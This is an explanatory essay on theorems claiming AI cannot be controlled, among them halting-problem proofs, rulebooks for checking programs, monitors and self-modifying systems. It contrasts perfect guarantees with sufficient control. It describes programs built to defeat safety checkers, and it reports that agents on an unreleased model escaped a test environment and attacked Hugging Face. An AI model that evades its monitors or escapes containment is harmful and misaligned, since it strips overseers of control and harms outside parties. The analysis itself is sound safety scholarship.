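# Perfect guarantees and sufficient control: what AI impossibility results show about AI risk

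## What it can mean to say that AI cannot be controlled

The AI control problem is how to keep an advanced AI system from causing outcomes that people have ruled out, and how to correct or stop it if it begins to cause them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the problem at length in a book on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In his framing, as *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) summarises it, people have to ensure that a superintelligence acts in their interests, and they can try to do so by limiting what it can do or by giving it goals that suit them.

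Several researchers have since concluded that the problem has no solution. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argued that the most people can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about present-day AI agents, which they describe as a language model coupled to a general computing device. They claim to show that no algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one.

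Readers of this work often confuse the claim that no one can guarantee that AI will never cause a catastrophe with the claim that AI will probably escape human control. If the second claim is true, so is the first, because no one can guarantee against something likely. But the lack of a guarantee does not show that AI is likely to escape control.

If an office building's boiler has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year, no one can guarantee that it will never break down, but it probably won't break down this year. The chance that it breaks down at least once is about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64% over fifty, so it will probably fail at some point in the next half-century. These forecasts depend on the yearly chance and the length of time, and nobody can work out either one from the lack of a guarantee.

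If a system is not certainly safe, there is some chance that it will cause harm, but that chance could be one in a billion or ninety-nine in a hundred. So the opposite of "certainly safe" is "possibly unsafe". Calling the system "probably unsafe" means that the chance of harm is above one half, which requires evidence about its size. A proof that establishes only that harm is possible does not show whether harm is likely or unlikely.

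### The two standards as formulas

The strict standard, a perfect guarantee, is certainty that the following statement is true:

$$\forall x \;\, \forall t \;\; \neg\, \mathrm{Harm}(S, x, t)$$

Here $S$ is a particular AI system, $x$ is anything it might receive or encounter, and $t$ is the time since it started running. $\mathrm{Harm}(S, x, t)$ means that $S$, faced with $x$, has caused one of the ruled-out outcomes by time $t$. The sign $\neg$ means "not" and $\forall$ means "for every", so the claim is that the system never causes the harm, whatever it encounters and however long it runs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a single failure refutes such a claim, but no finite list of passed tests proves it, because the system could still fail on the next input or at the next step.

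Risk managers usually work with a different formula, which expresses sufficient control:

$$P(\text{harm by time } T) \le \varepsilon$$

$P$ is a probability, given what the assessors know about the system and the setting where people will use it. $T$ is the end of a stated period, such as a year of service. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the highest probability that the decision-makers will accept. With $T$ set at one year, the boiler meets the standard if its owner accepts a 5% risk, but not if she accepts only 1%.

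A standard of sufficient control can still be strict. If the harm is human extinction, a reasonable person might set $\varepsilon$ at one in a million or far lower, and there may be no way to show that a given system meets that standard. Yampolskiy and some other writers hold that only certain safety is acceptable when extinction is at stake, which amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ at zero. That is a claim about what risk people ought to accept, so it needs its own defence, which no theorem about computers provides.

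### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Most proofs that AI cannot be controlled rest on computability theory, a branch of mathematics. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. A decision procedure is an algorithm that always stops with the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, long division gives a decision procedure for whether one whole number divides another evenly. A question is undecidable if no decision procedure for it exists.

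The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem: will a given computer program, run on a given input, eventually finish or run forever? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* recounts how Alan Turing, studying the foundations of mathematics in 1936, used an idealised computer to prove that no general method can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem.

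The halting problem has an asymmetry that matters for safety. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of running will show that it never stops. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to a kettle: watching can confirm that it boils but not that it never will. The claim "this AI never causes the harm" has the same form as "this program never stops".

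In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to questions about what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, unless such a question has the same answer for all programs, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it correctly tests if its input is a prime number. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, which an algorithm can check. By an argument similar to Rice's, no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones.

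An algorithm may still answer an undecidable question correctly for many programs, and people may still answer it for a particular program. The theorems rule out only an algorithm that answers correctly for every program.

### Five ways to ask for less than a perfect guarantee

An impossibility proof usually depends on several strict requirements at once. If one is relaxed, the proof may no longer apply, though a weaker limit or a higher resource requirement may take its place.

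The most familiar concession is to accept a small probability of harm instead of requiring certainty that a system is safe. Kang and Kim exclude this by definition. In their framework a statement is "assured" only when someone has a formal proof of it, and assurance has no degrees. They call a system that has passed every test without such a proof a lucky guesser. This definition suits a paper about proofs, but it is little help to an engineer choosing between two sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted software), one with ten years of clean operation and one that went into service yesterday, because both count as lucky guessers. Pérez-Acle states that his theorems concern the worst case and give no probability of harm.

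One can also ask whether a particular system can be controlled, rather than every possible system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. It notes that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Kang and Kim agree, and they describe how a proof about one program usually works. The prover looks for a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harm. The harm then never occurs, whatever the input and however long the program runs. Engineers have verified a working operating system with formal methods.

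How reassuring this is depends on the system. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, in which case the general problem returns. The CSER researchers replied that engineers could build a superintelligence that does not run arbitrary programs. That reply was easier to make in 2021 than it is now, when people routinely give AI agents a computer and let them write and run new code. The CSER researchers also warned that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict in practice, which they regarded as a great potential source of risk.

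A safeguard may work on ordinary cases and fail on the worst case. Pérez-Acle tested this with checkers that decide whether a program is safe. He generated 2.2 million small random programs, about 1.6% of which would at some point perform a forbidden operation, and had a checker run each one for a fixed number of steps. Among the longest programs, an eight-step run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step run missed 2.9%, and a 128-step run missed none. He then wrote programs to defeat the checkers. Each one contained a copy of its target checker, ran that copy on itself, and did the opposite of the checker's verdict. Every checker that took a shortcut misjudged the program written against it, at every time limit he tried. He acknowledges that the random programs do not resemble the code that real agents write, so the percentages cannot be applied to deployed AI. But the two trials show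 that "safe on ordinary inputs" is a much weaker assurance when someone, or the AI itself, is searching for the exceptions.

Yampolskiy's own argument depends heavily on how long control must last. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions about AI risk, restates what he said in a podcast interview as numbered premises. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says that guaranteeing it would be like writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. In the study's reconstruction, the conclusion is that no one can guarantee permanent safety. The premises about a century of flawless software do not show whether an AI system can be kept under control for the eighteen months until its replacement arrives. They would become relevant if each replacement brought a similar risk,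 as the example of the fifty-year boiler shows.

Finally, a system can be safe without anyone being able to certify that it is. Pérez-Acle gives an example built on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A program checks the even numbers one after another and performs a forbidden act only if it finds an exception. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, as most mathematicians believe. His run checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no exception. But to certify the program, someone would have to prove the conjecture, which nobody has done. Kang and Kim add that, for any consistent system of axioms fixed in advance, some safe programs cannot be proved safe within it.

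A system without a proof of safety can also be dangerous. In July 2026, as Kang and Kim recount, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that it had tested and validated the environment beforehand. The environment failed within days and the Goldbach program is very probably harmless, but neither came with a proof of safety.

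### What people mean by control

Definitions of control differ in strictness. Bostrom's wording, that people should *ensure* a superintelligence acts in their interests, can easily be read as requiring certainty. Other writers speak of human oversight that "adequately" constrains an AI system, which implies a threshold.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the literature for warning about loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery, which no method wins reliably. They let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as reliable. An engineer may promise that a machine will work 95% of the time, which allows about eighteen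 days of downtime a year, and a building manager may want a room kept within two degrees of 20°C. Either can be in control and still occasionally miss the target.

Chin and colleagues also give four reasons why no one ever has absolute control over AI or anything else. No one can be certain of achieving a goal. The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting may be badly designed or break down. No system has the capacity to counter every possible disturbance. And anyone who works through other people or agents gives them some of the power. If Chin and colleagues are right, boilers, delivery companies and governments lack a perfect guarantee too, so the lack of one is not by itself a reason to fear AI in particular.

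This does not refute Yampolskiy's position. Chin and colleagues want failures to be recoverable, and extinction is the standard example of one that is not. They also leave the required level of reliability open, so someone who thinks the stakes are infinite can accept their definition and still insist on a level that no engineer could reach. Their notion of control is also broader, because it covers people's ability to get what they care about, such as food or a working court system, which AI could disrupt without taking control of anything. The impossibility proofs address a narrower sense of control, which is people's ability to keep an AI system from causing the outcomes they have ruled out and to correct or stop it. Within that sense, one can still ask for either certainty or reliability.

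Different kinds of evidence bear on the two formulas. Mathematical proofs that nothing meets a stated description under stated assumptions mostly concern the strict formula, though a few theorems about probabilities or the difficulty of checking apply to the weaker one. Analysis of the arguments for AI catastrophe can show which of the two standards their conclusions need, but not whether their premises are true. Decision theorists can work out how low $\varepsilon$ should be, given the stakes and the losses from delay, but their answers are only as good as the values they assume. Engineers can use statistics to determine how small a failure rate a given number of trials can support. Researchers can measure in experiments how often a particular safeguard fails against a particular opponent, but the result may not hold against a stronger one. The record of deployed systems contains real failures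 under real conditions. One such failure refutes a claim of perfect safety, but estimating a failure rate takes many, along with a count of the occasions without failure.

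## Proofs that no procedure can check every program for safety

The best-known proof of this kind is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors posted as a preprint in 2016 and published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Its central argument, which takes less than a page, shows that an algorithm for recognising harmful programs could be used to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, no algorithm can always tell correctly whether a program is harmful.

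### A program that halts first and harms afterwards

The proof starts from the generous assumption that people have written, in a precise programming language, perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm to humans. Let $R$ be the AI's program and $D$ its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. Suppose a function $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$ always finishes, returning TRUE if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A controller could then simply call $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$, block $R$ if the answer is TRUE, and otherwise let it run.

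So everything depends on whether $\mathrm{Harm}$ can exist. To show that it cannot, the authors write a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair, consisting of any program $T$ and any input $I$ for that program. HaltHarm does two things in order:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Call HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time.

$T$ runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if $T$ finishes. It follows that

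$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \mathrm{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

If $\mathrm{Harm}$ existed, we could determine whether any program halts by putting it into HaltHarm and calling $\mathrm{Harm}$ on the result. No algorithm can do this for every program and input, so $\mathrm{Harm}$ cannot exist.

The Goldbach program from the previous section has this form, with the search for an exception as $T$. To judge it, $\mathrm{Harm}$ would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

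But the Goldbach program doesn't produce a contradiction by itself. An algorithm that ignores its input and always returns FALSE is a perfect checker for this program if the conjecture is true, and one that always returns TRUE is a perfect checker if the conjecture is false. One of them is right, although nobody can prove which. The contradiction appears only when a single algorithm has to be right about every pair of program and input.

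The difficulty also doesn't come from deciding what counts as harm. In HaltHarm, the harm is one clearly labelled instruction, and the only open question is whether the program will ever reach it. The proof uses no facts about intelligence, so it applies to ten-line programs as much as to a superintelligence.

### One program, every input

The theorem shows that no single algorithm is correct for all $R$ and all $D$. Researchers at CSER replied, as the previous section described, that engineers need verdicts on particular programs and can often get them. That is right but slightly incomplete, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and only its input changes. So there is at least one fixed program whose behaviour no algorithm can correctly predict on every input, because that program runs any program it is given.

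The strict standard, however, requires HaltHarm to avoid harm on every input, forever. HaltHarm fails because it does harm whenever someone gives it a $T$ that stops, so an engineer can quickly reject it. The theorem is a problem only for someone who wants to keep using HaltHarm and let through all the harmless inputs and no others.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A controller that blocks everything prevents all harm but fails this definition. They included the second condition because a superintelligence sealed off from the world would be of no use to anyone. Their corollary that containment is incomputable therefore rules out a controller that perfectly separates harmful from harmless actions, but not one that lets no harm through and sometimes blocks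 a harmless action.

The journal version of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" seems more careful on this point than the preprint. The preprint's abstract calls "such containment" impossible in principle, and the journal version changed this to "total containment". The closing pages note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that launching a phone app won't start a nuclear war. The paper expresses doubt that the same confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but adds that computability theory cannot answer that question. The theory shows a limit on using one AI "to guarantee a null catastrophic risk of another AI", meaning a risk of zero. The paper leaves open whether control will probably fail, so citing it as evidence that it will goes beyond what the paper claims.

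### Does a superintelligence have to run arbitrary programs?

To get from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computer, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They defend this partly by citing Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and enough discipline is in effect a universal machine. Anything as capable as a person could then work through any program.

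The CSER researchers turn Turing's remark around. People could in principle execute any program by hand, but they don't choose programs arbitrarily. They follow routines for reasons, as the researchers did when they decided to write a reply. A capable system would presumably also pick routines that are likely to finish and to help with its problem. The researchers add that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

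This reply works well for accidents, because engineers who aren't trying to build something like HaltHarm will rarely build one. It is weaker when somebody is trying. An AI agent that runs code from the internet will sometimes run code from such a person, and the agent may have goals that give it reason to make its own code hard to predict.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that the restrictions needed for safety would limit AI too much. They acknowledge that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) works for restricted programs in areas such as train scheduling, but they think AI able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what useful AI will need, and the theorem does not support it. Much of the later work is about how far people can restrict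 a system before it stops being useful.

### What Rice's theorem leaves out

Besides their theorem about harm, Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They reasoned that some programs display superintelligence and others don't, so Rice's theorem makes this property undecidable. Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, objected in the preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes.

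Fox calls a trait semantic if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. He calls every other trait syntactic. Speed is syntactic, because a programmer can slow a program down with pointless loops without changing its answers. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, because people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence, and nobody has shown whether an algorithm could recognise intelligent machines.

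A syntactic trait can still be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has an even number of lines and also halts. If one could, anyone could solve the halting problem by adding a blank line to each program with an odd number of lines. Fox also proves that a trait consisting of a semantic core plus a finite number of extra programs is still undecidable. He advises that people who want provable traits must define them partly by how the machine works, not only by what it does.

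Fox's objection does not affect the HaltHarm result, because the proof about harm relies directly on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem. But the objection does suggest a way around the result. Whether a program will ever cause harm is undecidable, but whether it will cause harm within its first billion steps is a syntactic question, because the answer depends on how fast the program runs. It can be answered by running the program in isolation for that many steps.

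### Building only systems that must stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They accept that no algorithm can tell, for every AI model, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. They propose that people start from a few components already proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve that property. People could build an unlimited number of models this way, all guaranteed to produce only acceptable outputs.

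Their main requirement is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network does, because it has a fixed number of layers, and each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations. If the input is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and in principle one could run the network on each and submit every output to the judge. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is impractical because even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly $10^{301}$ possible values.

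The paper also proposes a much less demanding approach, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears, instead of checking the network beforehand, and replace any output that fails with a preset one that passes. The combined system then satisfies the judge no matter what the network does, though it needs extra computing and loses some accuracy. The paper notes that somebody still has to write the judge. That is easy if the rule is that a number must lie between 0 and 1, but much harder if the rule is that an email must not contribute to a catastrophe.

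A language model produces text until it generates an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will, so developers set a maximum length. But an agent calls the model repeatedly inside an outer loop, which may also never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter or similar device that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also like there to be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to study each one. They say that forcing a system to stop makes its alignment something an algorithm can check, but doesn't make the system aligned.

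In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this gains much less than it seems to. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations among them. For any machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a finite grid of times and memory cells on which the machine starts, follows its rules and stops. Some finite structure satisfies that sentence exactly when the machine halts. So no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether some finite structure satisfies it, and none can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that exhaustive search can check one finite system, but that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware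 configurations.

This refutes Melo and colleagues only if a guarantee has to cover every configuration. They wanted to certify one system at a time, which Gumbau Mezquita agrees is possible in principle. He adds that it may take far too long, and compares it to chess, which has a finite number of positions, roughly $10^{44}$, but too many for anyone to search. Melo and colleagues had already conceded that exhaustive search has this problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for every sentence, so someone could still prove that one particular safety property holds in systems of every size. The main reason to require a guarantee for every configuration is that an AI might rewrite itself into one that nobody has checked.

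### Systems that rewrite themselves

To deal with programs that modify themselves, Gumbau Mezquita defines a function $\Phi$ that takes a program $x$ and returns the program that results from one round of self-modification. He shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again. Whether a program keeps its safety status under $\Phi$ is a property of the function it computes, and some programs have this property while others lack it, so the property is undecidable.

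The proof requires the new program to depend only on the function that the old one computed and not on its code, which is a strange requirement for a system that works by rewriting its code. It also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe. That suits a duty, such as always answering a request, but not a prohibition, which a program that does nothing can't violate. This second condition looks repairable, because Rice's theorem needs only one program that keeps its status and one that changes it.

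There is a more serious gap between the theorem and his conclusion that, even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell them whether the next version will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means giving an output on every input, and the modification turns any program into one that gives no output except, at most, on input zero. If the current version is safe, the next version is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The theorem holds only because it also covers programs that weren't safe to begin with. His conclusion may hold for other kinds of self-modification, but each would need its own proof. The argument may also have changed, since Pérez-Acle cites a third version of the paper under a different title.

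Even if the conclusion held in general, developers could avoid the need for prediction by having the system produce its next version without running it, checking that version as a new program, and only then switching over. Gumbau Mezquita treats this pause as a sacrifice, since the system has to wait for each verdict, and he notes that certifying each successive version never certifies all future ones. He also applies his result to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI, so a chain of supervisors always has an uncertified one at the top. This is a fair objection to claims of certainty, but an uncertified supervisor can still catch most of what goes wrong. Gumbau Mezquita himself says his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

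### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle, also in a preprint, covers the most ground and gives as much attention to what remains possible as to what doesn't. In his set-up, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other listing forbidden ones. Each entry must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He asks whether both rulebooks can be complete for three rules: never perform a forbidden operation (he calls this "opening the safe"), never let a published report depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request.

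The gatekeeper can have a rulebook that certifies every program that opens the safe, but not one that certifies every program that never does. If a program opens the safe at step 4,000, the number 4,000 is the certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and watch it happen. But some programs open the safe only after a calculation finishes, and these are permitted only if the calculation never finishes. Certificates for all the permitted ones would therefore settle the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

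The other two rules are harder to check, because neither compliance nor violation always has a certificate. Suppose a program publishes a line when it receives one secret memo, and has so far published nothing when it receives the other. It may be leaking the secret or just be slow, and waiting longer may not settle which. For the rule about requests, no finite record covers all future customers, and a customer without an answer today might get one tomorrow.

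Pérez-Acle then proves that evidence can confirm that a program follows a rule about visible behaviour exactly when some finite record is enough to establish this, whatever the program does afterwards. He advises rewriting requirements in that form where possible, for instance by requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. This is useful advice, but the new requirement is checkable partly because it is a different requirement, and a program could publish its statement and then open the safe.

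He also shows that it is easy to construct a safe program that a rulebook misses. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook wrong. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe but missing from the rulebook. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. Adding it to the rulebook creates a new rulebook that misses another safe program. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers. None of the certifiers approved the program written for it, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

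### What a time limit buys, and at what price

Few real systems let a program run forever. With a limit of $T$ steps, a procedure can always determine whether a program opens the safe by running it in isolation for $T$ steps. The Goldbach program passed this test at every limit that Pérez-Acle tried, up to a million steps. That's unsurprising, since other searches have found no exception to the conjecture below $4 \times 10^{18}$. To make sure the test could fail a program, he ran a similar one built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

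Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, even one that reads the code, can judge every program correctly in far fewer than $T$ steps. The proof uses the kind of program that defeated his checkers in the previous section, which obtains the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act before the limit, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about $T$ steps on that program, up to a constant factor. In one of his trials, a checker simulated the program for only half the limit and permitted it, and the program opened the safe three steps after the halfway mark. Such a program needs only a few hundred characters, however large $T$ is.

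Whether an exact check is practical depends on the limit placed on the program. If a program may run for an hour, the check takes something like another hour of computing, which many organisations would gladly accept. If the only limit is the computer's memory, the check is infeasible, because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states and the check may have to go through a comparable number of steps. Even very small programs can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with five working states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and one with six that takes more than $10^{36534}$.

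Pérez-Acle's programs are deterministic and closed, so a rehearsal in isolation matches the real run exactly. An AI agent's program might read a web page that changes between the two, so its rehearsal may not match. The usual remedy is a monitor that watches the real run and blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. A monitor doesn't have to predict anything, so the impossibility proofs don't apply to it, but it works only where the harm takes the form of an operation that software can recognise and stop in time.

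Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right with probability at least two-thirds on every program, one could turn it into an ordinary algorithm that is always right, which cannot exist for these rules without a time limit. That probability is over the checker's random choices, so the result doesn't limit how often a checker can be right about the programs people actually submit.

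### A list that leaves some safe programs out

A gatekeeper does not usually need to classify every program. It needs to admit the ones it has an obligation to admit and keep out the forbidden ones. Pérez-Acle writes this as

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

where $P$ is the set of permitted programs, $O$ is the subset that the gatekeeper must admit, and $A$ is the set that it does admit. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can satisfy this condition exactly when some decidable set lies between $O$ and $P$. If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, $O$ equals $P$ and the task is impossible. If it only has to admit programs of some simple and recognisable form, the task can be easy.

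The Linux operating system already works this way for small programs that extend its core. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are in fact safe. Such a verifier would reject the Goldbach program, with little practical loss, because the program contains the forbidden operation and nobody has proved that it never performs it.

The strict standard is attainable here, though the phrase "AI cannot be controlled" tends to obscure this. If the gatekeeper's list is sound, no program on it will perform the forbidden operation on any permitted run, however long the run lasts. That guarantee is perfect, at least for the operation that people have named. The proofs show that a gatekeeper cannot give this guarantee and also admit every safe program.

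Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a crude check refuses, using very small machines. He took every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states, and admitted only those in which the forbidden operation appeared nowhere. This crude list never admitted a forbidden machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the corresponding share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods lose fewer safe programs. Among all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small test language, his sound methods certified 98.2% as either safe or unsafe. These programs are too small to show how much useful work a real AI agent would lose, but the falling shares suggest that crude lists refuse a larger share of safe programs as programs grow.

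### Random programs and programs written to deceive

The previous section's simulations of 2.2 million random programs show why ordinary software testing works as well as it does. Most unsafe programs performed a forbidden operation early in their run. At every program length, the median unsafe program first did so between steps 2 and 6. Even among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, 99% of the unsafe ones had done so by about step 21. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in all.

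No fixed test length is safe for all program sizes, though. The eight-step test missed about 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions but none of those with four. Lengthening the test removed the errors for the rule about opening the safe, but not for the rule about secrets, where every test of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs at two of the longer settings and found that every one published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds.

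He concludes that the obstruction is rare among programs drawn at random but certain among programs written against a particular checker. The second claim is a theorem, but the first is a measurement and may not carry over to useful programs. These often delay an action on purpose, as a backup scheduled for midnight does, so a short test could do worse on them than on random programs.

He suggests asking three questions to tell whether his theorems apply to a given system. The first is whether the agent can submit code in a fully general language with no limit on running time. The second is whether the rule concerns what a program visibly does rather than what its text contains, and the third is whether every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check. The results about incomplete rulebooks apply only if all three answers are yes. Many deployed agents have timeouts, and for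 them the relevant result is the one about how much computation an exact check takes.

| Result | What it quantifies over | Weaker standards it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: no algorithm decides whether a program will do harm | Every program with every input, with a correct verdict each time | Verdicts on particular programs; controllers that also block some harmless actions; a small accepted probability of harm |
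| Fox: traits that depend only on inputs and outputs are undecidable, unless all programs or none have them | Every program | Traits that include a limit on time or memory, some of which are decidable |
| Melo and colleagues: alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, decidable for models that must stop | Every model, in the negative result; one halting model at a time, in the positive one | Filtering each output; forcing the system to stop |
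| Gumbau Mezquita: no algorithm certifies safety across all finite systems | Every safety property that a logical sentence can express, over every finite structure | Exhaustive checks of one small system; a proof of one property for all sizes |
| Gumbau Mezquita: no algorithm decides whether self-modification preserves safety status | Every program, safe or unsafe, under one rule of modification that meets his conditions | Checking each new version before it runs; forbidding further modification |
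| Pérez-Acle: no complete rulebook of safe programs | Every program, with unlimited running time and a certificate for each verdict | Confirming violations; a sound list that omits some safe programs; monitors that block the operation |
| Pérez-Acle: an exact check under a time limit costs about as much as running the program | Every program, with a checker that is always right | Paying the full cost; faster checkers that sometimes err or abstain |

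## Theorems about probable safety, partial checks and cost

Most of the undecidability proofs don't apply if we accept a small chance of harm, or a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. Several researchers have since claimed to prove that even approximate safety is unattainable, requires too many resources, or can't be confirmed by testing. Other researchers have found tasks that are impossible to do exactly but possible to do almost exactly.

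### A tolerance that shrinks as inputs grow

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, makes the broadest claim, with five mathematical arguments against the possibility of safe AI. One of its stated assumptions is that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads it to catastrophe. But it also claims that its impossibility results hold when people tolerate a small rate of error.

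The most solid of the five arguments concerns the difficulty of checking. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input, and its error is the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. For any logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables, there is a policy that reads $m$ bits, one for each variable, and acts safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for all values of its variables.

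Checking whether a formula is a tautology is a coNP-complete problem. A counterexample, once found, quickly proves that a formula is not a tautology, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula, and most experts doubt that one exists. So there is probably no fast way to verify perfect safety for every policy.

This argument extends to a tolerance above zero. If the formula is not a tautology, the policy fails on at least one of the $2^m$ possible inputs, so its error is at least $2^{-m}$. A verifier that could confirm an error of at most $\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ below $2^{-m}$, would therefore recognise tautologies.

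But the condition $\varepsilon < 2^{-m}$ is very restrictive, because $2^{-m}$ shrinks as inputs get longer. It drops below one in a billion once inputs reach 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, so at that tolerance the theorem doesn't apply to inputs of 30 bits or more. Yao writes instead that a tolerance of one in a billion, typical of high-stakes engineering, falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. At this tolerance, someone can draw inputs at random, run the policy on each, and estimate the share that fail. This takes billions of runs, but the number depends on $\varepsilon$ and not on the length of the input.

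The preprint contains a useful warning about the units of $\varepsilon$. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year to about one in a thousand would require a failure rate of around $3 \times 10^{-14}$ per decision. Even this tolerance is below the theorem's threshold only when inputs have 44 bits or fewer.

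Another theorem is meant to show that no alignment technique can make every policy easy to verify. Yao hides a trap in a policy by using a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The policy acts catastrophically whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. A tester who tried ten random inputs would therefore catch the trap 99.9% of the time. A trap has to be rare to be hard to find by this kind of testing.

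### Safe policies with zero volume

Yao also argues that training can't find a safe policy. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so one can picture each network as a point in a space with a dimension for every parameter. According to the preprint, the safe networks have zero volume in this space, just as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper, so a point chosen at random would almost never be a safe network.

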